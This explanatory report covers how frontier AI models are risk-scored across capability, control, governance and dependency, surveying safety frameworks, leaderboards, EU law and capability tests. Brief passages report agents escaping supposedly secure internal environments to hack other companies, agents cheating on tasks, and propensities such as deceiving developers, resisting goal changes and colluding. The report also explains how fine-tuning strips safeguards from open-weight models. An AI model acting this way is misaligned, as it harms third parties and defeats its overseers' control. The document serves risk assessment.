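# Scoring the Risk of Frontier AI Models by Capability, Control, Governance and Dependency

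## What a frontier-model risk score is

A frontier-model risk score is a rating of how much danger a highly capable, general-purpose AI model poses. It may be a number, a letter grade or a tier such as "high" or "critical". Developers use these scores to decide which protections a new model needs, and outside organisations use them to compare models or their developers. The practice is recent. In 2023, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers set out in advance how they would test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several independent leaderboards appeared in 2026.

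The risk a frontier model poses depends on four factors: what the model can do (capability), how well technical safeguards constrain it (control), how well its developer is run and overseen (governance), and how much others rely on it (dependency). Most published ratings measure one or two of these factors.

### Frontier models and severe harm

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model can lose this status as more capable models appear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, concentrates on the risks that arise at the frontier.

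Frontier models are hard to assess because they can be used for so many things. The maker of a narrow system, such as a program that reads X-rays, can list the uses it expects and examine each one. Assessors of a frontier model must also consider uses that nobody intended, including foreseeable misuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems.

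The standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Frontier-model scores use the safety meaning, so they count the harm a model could do by helping someone build a weapon, but not the money it could lose its maker.

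Severe or catastrophic harm means harm far beyond an ordinary product fault, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or an attack that cripples critical infrastructure. The risks covered most often in the policies METR compared are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the arrival of further dangerous abilities. Some policies also cover models that copy themselves from server to server, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. A threat path is a specific chain of steps from a model's ability to a severe harm. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable threat paths and working out the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each.

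There is no agreed measure of "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk-management non-profit SaferAI, found that thresholds in the twelve companies' policies often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Two developers can therefore both call a model high-risk but mean quite different amounts of harm.

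### The four factors

Capability is what a model can do when testers fully draw out its abilities, especially those that could cause severe harm. A careless test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "frontier capability assessment" for procedures meant to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Microsoft rates a model's capability as low, medium, high or critical. On its scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model rated medium gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who wants to develop a known weapon. A model rated critical significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill, or gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat.

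Control is the set of technical means that keep a model from causing harm: trained conduct, safeguards against misuse, monitoring, containment, and security of the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Published control scores each cover a part of this:

- MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades chat models on their responses to single prompts about a fixed list of hazards.
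- Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers misuse safeguards and also the conduct of agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. One of its tests counts how often agents cheat to complete ordinary work.

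Honesty also belongs under control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents Concordia AI's monitoring platform, treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

Governance consists of the rules, roles, checks and outside oversight that determine whether a developer applies its controls, keeps them in place and corrects them when they fail. It includes who can stop a release and what happens to an employee who reports a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest published rating of governance. The institute, a non-profit, gathers evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including legal structure and whistleblower protection. A panel of seven experts then grades this evidence.

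Dependency is how far people, organisations and services rely on a model, and how hard it would be to replace or withdraw. Reach is the number of users and systems a model touches. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but this figure measures reach and doesn't measure how many of those people could switch to another product tomorrow. A translation app with millions of users may have several close substitutes, while a single hospital network that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one model may be unable to do without it for a day.

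High capability and high dependency raise the risk, while strong control and strong governance lower it. A high score does not mean the same thing in every published rating, so readers have to check which end of each scale is safe. A high grade from the Future of Life Institute is good, a high percentage in most of Gray Swan's tests is bad, and a "high" level at Microsoft means the model could do more damage.

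### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Google DeepMind's thresholds concern inherent risk because they mark abilities that may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

OpenAI's policy shows how a developer moves from inherent to residual risk. A model reaches the policy's High threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offer. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risk. The safeguards lower the residual risk, but the inherent risk stays the same because the model's underlying ability does not change.

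Stelling and colleagues describe the general form of such a rule. The developer picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a test result, and a measurable sign that safeguards work. If the danger sign reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. The developer must also argue that this keeps residual risk below its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept.

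An assessor can easily confuse inherent risk with residual risk. Microsoft's lowest risk level for weapons covers both a model that does not respond to questions about such attacks and a model that responds only with public information. A model that refuses may still have high inherent risk, because someone may find a way around the refusal, whereas a model with no dangerous help to give has low inherent risk. Microsoft's policy provides for testing that draws out a model's full abilities, which should distinguish the two cases if done well.

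### Composite scores and factor profiles

A composite score combines the scores on several factors into one number, grade or tier. A factor profile lists those scores separately. The Future of Life Institute publishes both a grade for each of six domains and an overall grade that averages them. Results within a single factor can also be merged or kept separate. Artificial Analysis merges five evaluations of refusal into one index, whereas Gray Swan lists a model's result on each benchmark.

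A composite is easier to rank and remember, but a profile shows weaknesses that an average might hide. Either can be relative or absolute. MLCommons explains that a good grade on its benchmark means low or lower risk relative to a reference set of accessible current models, within the hazards tested, not that a system is free of risk. A good grade is therefore a modest achievement if the reference models are poor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade against absolute standards, so every company can fail.

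### Models, deployments and companies

A risk score may apply to a model, one deployment of it, or the company behind it. The model is the trained system. A deployment is one arrangement for using the model, with its own users, filters, tools and permissions. NVIDIA's policy accounts for this difference by basing its risk categories on the intended use and level of autonomy as well as the model's abilities.

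The same model can have very different residual risk in different deployments. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers (separate filters that screen requests or answers), reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them that way. This comparison is fair for assessing the risk from attackers, but it is a poor guide to which developer trained its model better, because filters may account for part of a closed model's result.

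A developer's internal use of a model is also a deployment, and the public may never see it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often run models internally without safeguards. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes cases in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. A score for the public product would not have covered those deployments.

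Company scores cover a developer's conduct, including how it tests, what it discloses, and who can overrule whom. Some cover only what a company has put in writing. Stelling and colleagues, for example, score published policies and caution that documented commitments may not match practice.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report shows how treating a company's grade as a model's grade could mislead a reader. Anthropic received a C+, the highest overall grade among the nine companies. The report's introduction describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended,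 citing national security.

The grade and the order are compatible. The panel judged how responsibly Anthropic behaves compared with a standard, while the government acted on what one model might make possible. The order does not prove that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, but it would have surprised a customer who took the best grade in the industry as clearance for every Anthropic product. A low grade can also be misread. DeepSeek's F reflects poor safety practice and does not imply that the company had built the most dangerous model. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies.

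A company's past conduct also doesn't guarantee how it will treat its next model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, said that companies have backed away from commitments to release new systems only with safety measures suited to those systems' capabilities.

### Users and published instruments

Developers want to know which safeguards a model needs and whether they can release it. Regulators want to know whether developers have set meaningful thresholds and keep to them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Governments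 also assess models themselves, sometimes out of public view. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but was not publishing it.

Buyers who build a model into a product have a narrower interest in how it will behave there and what liability they might take on. Investors look for risks to the company as a whole. Members of the public and campaign groups mostly want to know whether companies keep their voluntary promises, and where those promises fall short of what a law could require.

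No standard instrument appears to serve all these users or cover all four factors. The four-factor scheme organises partial instruments, eight of which are listed below. A dash means that the instrument does not score the factor.

| Instrument | What it scores | Capability | Control | Governance | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Companies | – | Safeguards, internal monitoring | Yes | – |
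| Framework assessment (Stelling and colleagues) | Companies' written policies | – | Promised measures | Promised measures | – |
| Microsoft's risk levels (METR) | Models | Yes | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA's risk categories (METR) | Models in an intended use | Yes | – | – | – |
| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Models, closed ones as served | – | Refusals | – | – |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Models and agents | – | Safeguards, agent conduct | – | – |
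| AI Security Leaderboard (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | Models' safeguards | – | Cost of breaking safeguards | – | – |
| Chat model benchmark (MLCommons) | Chat models | – | Responses to hazardous prompts | – | – |

The AI Safety Index has a dash under capability even though several of its indicators concern tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers grade how well a company runs and reports those tests, which is a matter of governance. A company could earn full marks for thorough tests that found its model was dangerous.

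## Choosing what to score and which factors to include

The choice of factors depends on the decision the score will inform. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what strangers could do with them, since it cannot take them back. A hospital considering building its records system on the same model needs to know how it would cope if the developer withdrew the model. A scorer with no decision in mind may measure whatever is easiest to test. Capability evaluation is the dominant method for analysing these risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues find less systematic attention to deployment context and to affordances, the tools, access and other opportunities a model's setup gives it.

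### From the decision to the factors

After naming the decision, the scorer has to specify what the score applies to. "The model" is too vague, because one model usually exists in several versions. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "model" in a risk assessment as all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. When two models are compared, the word means a single version of each.

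The next step is to list threat paths. The web page for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a framework from Shanghai, sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine control, accidents from operators' errors or the model's misjudgments, and systemic risks from a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions. Under a stricter policy reviewed by Stelling and colleagues, one developer considers a capability area only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm and find tests that closely track the danger. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

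The scorer then keeps only the factors that could change the decision. To test a factor, the scorer can imagine its best and worst plausible values and see whether the decision would differ between them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes either one worse than a proprietary release would. If this is right, those risks cannot change a choice between open-weight and proprietary release, but they would matter in deciding whether to deploy the model at all.

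### Three tests for a factor

A factor belongs in the score if someone can observe it, the scorer can explain how it affects harm, and no other factor already counts it.

The mechanism test is narrower than the standard definition of a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues take that definition from ISO, the international standards body, which counts anything that could produce risk, alone or in combination with other things. Almost anything about a model or its maker could qualify under that definition. Poor security for the weights passes the mechanism test because a thief could run the stolen model without its filters. The number of weights, or parameters, is a weaker candidate. It affects harm only through what the model can do, so it adds little once good capability tests exist.

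What a scorer can observe depends on who they are and when they are scoring. A developer can watch for abuse of a service it runs, but it can't track how a model is used once people have downloaded it. Nobody can observe some important factors, such as how many people would want to use a model for an attack. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) met this problem in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* when it tested AI agents that collaborate to commit fraud. It gave no risk rating because, it said, model capability alone cannot determine the risk. Leaving a score blank is better than guessing, provided that nobody later reads the blank as a zero.

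### Counting refusals twice

Double counting is easy to miss because the duplicate often has a different name. Suppose a composite score gives 25% each to capability, safety, control and governance. Each factor is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The safety factor is the average of the model's refusal rate for harmful requests and its score on an honesty test. The control factor is the average of the same refusal rate and a rating for the security of the model's weights.

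Refusals make up half the score for each of two factors, so they determine 25% of the total. Honesty and weight security determine 12.5% each. If the developer raises the refusal rate from 60 to 90, the composite rises by 7.5 points. It would have risen by 3.75 if refusals had counted only under control. The developer would need to raise the security rating by 60 points to gain 7.5 points on the composite. This gives developers a reason to treat refusals as twice as important as security, although nobody chose that weighting.

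Counting a measurement under two factors also doubles the effect of its errors. If the test prompts are too easy and overstate the refusal rate by 20 points, the composite comes out 5 points too high instead of 2.5. The remedy is to count each measurement under only one factor. Refusals and honesty both belong under control, so the separate safety factor is left empty and the scorer can delete it.

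Factors can also overlap within a single test. Shanghai AI Lab describes its tasks on hazardous biology and chemistry as measuring both what a model knows and how readily it refuses to share that knowledge. Scorers need to keep the two results separate, because combining them into a capability score would make a knowledgeable model that refuses look less capable than it is. Scoring its refusals again under control would then credit the model twice for the same behavior.

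Two related measurements should still be scored separately if one can change while the other stays the same. For example, the Code of Practice lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity, its term for a model's inclinations. A model may be able to deceive well but seldom do so, and further training could change the tendency without affecting the ability.

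### Three published lists

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, has a much longer list of risk sources. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use a scheme of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The table shows where each list's items fall among the four factors.

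| List | Purpose | Capability | Control | Governance | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII | Deciding which models carry extra legal duties | Size, data, compute, modalities, test results | – | – | User numbers only |
| Code of Practice | Finding a model's risks | 14 capabilities | Propensities, oversight, security, removal of guardrails | – | User numbers only |
| Environment, threat and capability | Setting limits on risk | Enabling capability | Oversight mechanisms, misalignment | Regulatory environment only | Infrastructure dependencies |

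### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

*Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

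Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on benchmarks and evaluations. The other two describe its reach. The law presumes a high impact on the internal market when a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left the wording of the criteria unchanged when it amended the act in July 2026.

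The first three criteria overlap heavily. A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 10^25 operations, which is right at the legal presumption. A scorer who gave points for parameters, data and compute separately would count the scale of training several times over. The law avoids this trap by not adding points. *Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so one of them can carry the decision. For models that power agents, the AI Act Service Desk explains that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

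Annex XIII leaves out safeguards, the model's propensities and the quality of the developer's governance. Leaving out safeguards makes sense for the annex's purpose, because designation triggers the duty to manage systemic risk. A provider that could avoid designation through good safeguards would then have no duty to keep them.

The treatment of reach is harder to defend. Both user counts depend on registration, so they can miss people who download a model and run it on their own machines. The recital allows thresholds to reflect how a provider places a model on the market, but none of the seven criteria covers whether the weights are public. The counts also don't show how many users could switch to another model.

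### The Code of Practice's risk sources

The Code of Practice requires its signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. To help them, the code provides a non-exhaustive list of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk.

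The capabilities range from offensive hacking to long-term planning and the automation of AI research. The propensities include hallucination (producing false information), lawlessness, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. The last group is the most varied, covering access to tools and physical systems, the release strategy, the level of human oversight, theft of the weights, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Including these factors alongside capabilities avoids the narrow focus on capability that Ziosi and colleagues criticise.

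The list would work badly as a scoring sheet because some entries overlap and others would be hard to observe. It includes both vulnerability to model theft and poor infrastructure security, which is one of the main reasons a theft would succeed. It also puts the ability to operate autonomously under capabilities and gives the degree of autonomy as an example of human oversight. A scorer could separate these last two, since a very autonomous model may work under close supervision, but would have to define them carefully. The motivation of malicious actors is an example of an entry that would be hard to observe.

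These are weaknesses only if someone uses the list for something other than finding risks. For a company looking for risks, an overlap only adds some reading, while a gap could make it miss a threat path. The more important omission is governance, which the code treats as a form of mitigation and covers in separate commitments. A scorer who borrowed only the risk sources would have no factor for a board that ignores its own safety team. The list also includes the number of users but not how hard the model would be to replace.

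### Environment, threat and capability

The Chinese scheme has far fewer headings. Deployment environment means the setting and constraints a model operates under, including its users, regulation and oversight. Threat source means whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. Enabling capability means the abilities that make a harmful scenario possible unless further safeguards are added. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

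Shanghai AI Lab uses the three headings to work out two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, drawn from a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The idea of a yellow line goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below it and more rigorous safety measures for models above it. The lines divide models into three zones:

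- Green: routine deployment with continuous monitoring.
- Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- Red: suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk.

The laboratory applied the zones to 18 models available by July 2025. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none reached it for cyber offence. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so these results are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current systems. Under the scheme, risk depends on the deployment, but the laboratory assigned zones to models, so a reader cannot tell whether a green model would stay green in a less protected setting.

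The setting can change quickly. In an update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that by late 2025 open models accounted for about a third of token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They list this shift among their reasons for a new assessment because it changes who can obtain a strong model and under what conditions.

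Tse and colleagues add a fourth heading, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses a threshold when environment, threat and capability together exceed that resilience. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where DNA suppliers screen their orders but unacceptable in one where they do not. However, the framework has no unit for measuring resilience.

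The headings also overlap. Monitoring by the provider makes the deployment environment safer, and it also reduces the threat from outsiders because the provider can revoke their access. Scoring each heading separately could credit the same monitoring twice. Tse and colleagues recommend one judgment across all the dimensions instead of a test for each. This reduces the risk of double counting but makes the result harder for a second assessor to reproduce. The developer's governance has no separate heading, though the framework covers it at a later stage.

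### One model, two deployments

A hypothetical model can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The developer first offers it as a hosted service, so the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in requests. The developer can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. If researchers find a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for every customer at once.

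Later the developer publishes the weights. The model is as good at finding flaws as before, but most of the controls are gone. Only its safety training comes with the download, and that is fragile. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can undo it with a few harmful examples, and Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples itself. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards once and repost the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

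The capability score therefore stays the same while control falls from strong to weak. A single score for the model would be wrong for at least one of the two arrangements, so each deployment needs its own score. If the developer had tested only the hosted version with its filters on, the open release would look like a sudden jump in capability rather than a loss of control. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

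The contrast between the two deployments is not absolute, since some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, which can also override its safeguards. Running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which many would-be attackers lack. Publishing the weights also adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere, and it gives defenders a model they can adapt and run on their own systems. These factors affect how much the danger grows, but they don't restore the developer's controls. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) holds that severe and hard-to-reverse consequences call for evaluation before deployment and for keeping some means of intervention. A developer that publishes the weights gives up much of its ability to intervene.

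A developer can move between the two arrangements in steps. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, did this with its GLM-5.3 model. Citing dual-use risks, it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an online interface. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Each step was a new deployment of the same model and needed its own score.

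### Few factors or many

A score based only on capability would be the same for the hosted and downloadable versions of a model, which is a strong reason to include more factors. Leaving a factor out effectively gives it a weight of zero. A longer list also makes it harder for a developer to earn a good score by improving one well-known measurement.

Each new factor needs evidence and has to be checked against all the others for overlap. Four factors make 6 pairs, while the 37 entries in the Code of Practice make 666. Long lists also dilute serious failures. In an equally weighted average of 37 factors, a developer that left its model weights completely unprotected would lose at most 2.7 points out of 100. A short list is also more predictable, because a company can estimate its training compute before it starts and know whether the EU's presumption will apply.

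A scorer can combine the two approaches by using a long list to search for threat paths, then scoring only the factors that pass the three tests for the decision at hand. For the developer about to publish its weights, the remaining factors would include the model's ability to carry out attacks, how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, and what attackers can already download. The scorer would leave out the number of customers on the hosted service, because it has little bearing on what a stranger could do with the weights. The hospital would need to know how quickly it could move to another model, which is not on any of the three lists.

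## Scoring capability

Scorers rate capability one threat path at a time, because a model that excels at finding software flaws may be little help to someone trying to grow a virus. They choose a path and tests for it, draw out the model's full ability, compare the result with a baseline and place it on a scale. Their choices along the way can change the same model's score by several points.

### From a threat path to a test

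With the path chosen, the scorer asks experts what stops people from completing it today. Many people can read about a dangerous virus, for example, but few have the laboratory skill to produce one, and a test of textbook biology would miss that obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three designs:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's test results with those of an earlier model that the developer already considers safe enough. It takes days.
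- A bottleneck assessment looks for the specific abilities that would remove an obstacle. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions.
- A threat simulation plays through a large part of the attack with harmless substitutes. It is the most realistic design and the most expensive, so developers cannot run one for every model.

A developer can often stop at the first design if the new model does worse than an older one that needed no special protection.

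Bottleneck assessments are best at ruling out danger. If an attack requires a skill that neither the attacker nor the model has, it fails however good the model is at everything else. This argument is wrong if the experts named the wrong obstacle, or if the attacker can get the missing skill from a second model. Testers miss the second problem when they examine each model alone.

### What each kind of test can show

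Question sets are the easiest evidence to gather, and testers can compare a model's scores with people's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its own questions to experts to set a baseline. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). A model that beats those scores has expert knowledge, but it may still be unable to guide a beginner through a failed experiment.

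Agent tasks test what a model can do. In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan and complete a whole attack. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

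Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give the model to only one, and compare success rates. Small studies leave a lot of uncertainty. If 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed with ordinary internet access, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −3 to 33. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a study this small would be weak evidence of safety. Uplift studies can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

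In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and follow up on whatever looks promising. They can find abilities that no fixed test covers. But two specialists may judge the same model differently, so their findings are better for spotting a danger than for tracking it from one model to the next.

The most serious misreading of this evidence is to treat a test of knowledge as a test of execution. The error shows up when a model answers questions well but fails to do the work or help someone else do it. Results can also differ between short and long exercises. In July 2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. Testers guard against the misreading by testing both knowledge and execution and recording which steps of the threat path each test covers.

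### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. Elicitation is the effort to avoid such failures. Testers vary the prompts, supply software that lets the model use tools, and often test a version that rarely refuses, so that they do not mistake a refusal for inability. Some also train the model further on the dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage. It also suggests leaving a safety margin, because outsiders often find better techniques in the months after a release.

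Computing budgets have become a large part of elicitation. According to AISI, earlier models plateaued quickly, so a bigger budget mostly added cost. AISI has since run newer agents for much longer. Its paper *More compute, more capability* measures ability by a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the frontier horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens for any agent to solve them.

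A score that is still rising when the test stops is a sign of weak elicitation and is only a lower bound. AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and checks whether the hardest task they can complete has stopped changing. More compute does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The gains are largest on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see if it succeeds.

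A scorer measuring what a model can do should use the larger budget of 50 million tokens, even though a run of that size may cost more than some attackers would pay. Token prices keep falling, so a score based on today's prices would soon be too low.

### Baselines

If a novice using the model falls well short of an expert on the key steps, the bottleneck probably remains. The comparison is fair only if the experts have enough time, reference books and a reason to try hard, because almost any model will look strong against experts who lack them.

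The baseline for uplift is a novice with ordinary tools, and the scorer has to decide which tools count as ordinary. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021. If the baseline included last year's chatbots, each new model might appear to add almost nothing, even though the total help available had grown greatly.

Using earlier models as a baseline has the same weakness. Ten releases that each improve slightly on the last can add up to a large improvement, so a scorer should also compare the newest model with a fixed reference point. Earlier models are more useful for estimating what attackers already have. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

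### From a test result to a score out of 10

AISI's 14-hour cyber horizon can serve as a worked example. Horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling adds the same number of points, is a natural choice. The scorer picks a lower anchor L, which scores 0, and an upper anchor U, which scores 10. The score for a horizon H is then

score = 10 × log(H / L) / log(U / L).

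Suppose L is 15 minutes, a quick exercise for a professional, and U is 40 hours, a working week. Fourteen hours is 56 times the lower anchor and 40 hours is 160 times, so the score is 10 × log 56 / log 160, or 7.9. The 2-hour result from the smaller budget would have scored 4.1. Other anchors give very different answers:

| Scale | Score for 2 hours | Score for 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 40 hours, logarithmic | 4.1 | 7.9 |
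| 15 minutes to 20 hours, logarithmic | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 15 minutes to 160 hours, logarithmic | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 hour to 40 hours, logarithmic | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| 0 to 40 hours, linear | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The same 14-hour result scores anywhere from 3.5 to 9.2 depending on the anchors, so the choice of anchors needs to be based on the threat path. An upper anchor of 20 hours meets this requirement because AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly that long to complete "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network. A score of 10 would then mean that the model can handle tasks about as long as that attack. The lower anchor could be the length of the longest task that freely available tools can already complete. It is better to publish the anchors before seeing the results, because a scorer who picks them afterward can produce almost any score.

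The scale will also become outdated as models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, frontier models would go from 7.9 to 10 on the first scale in about seven months. Scorers can allow scores above 10 or publish a new scale, but if they cap scores at 10, all later models will look equally dangerous.

### General capability indices

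Individual tests wear out too. They tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The sign is a cluster of models with nearly perfect scores, which the test can no longer tell apart. A test that every model fails is just as uninformative. Testers respond by writing harder tasks or by linking many tests on one scale, as Epoch does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

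expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope, α, determines how sharply the test separates models with capabilities near D. Epoch estimates all three from a large set of results, so it can compare models that were never run on the same test.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates closely matched models better, but over a narrower range of ability.

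The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing, so equal differences in score may not correspond to equal differences in ability. The same objection applies to the 0 to 10 scale above, whose spacing depends on the choice of a logarithm.

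Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models can also receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. A model built for biological design, for example, could get an unremarkable score. The index is more useful as a warning than as a measure of capability, and an unexpected jump is a reason to run the tests for each threat path.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability because it is known early and doesn't require agreement on tests. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,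 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which produce more capability from the same compute.

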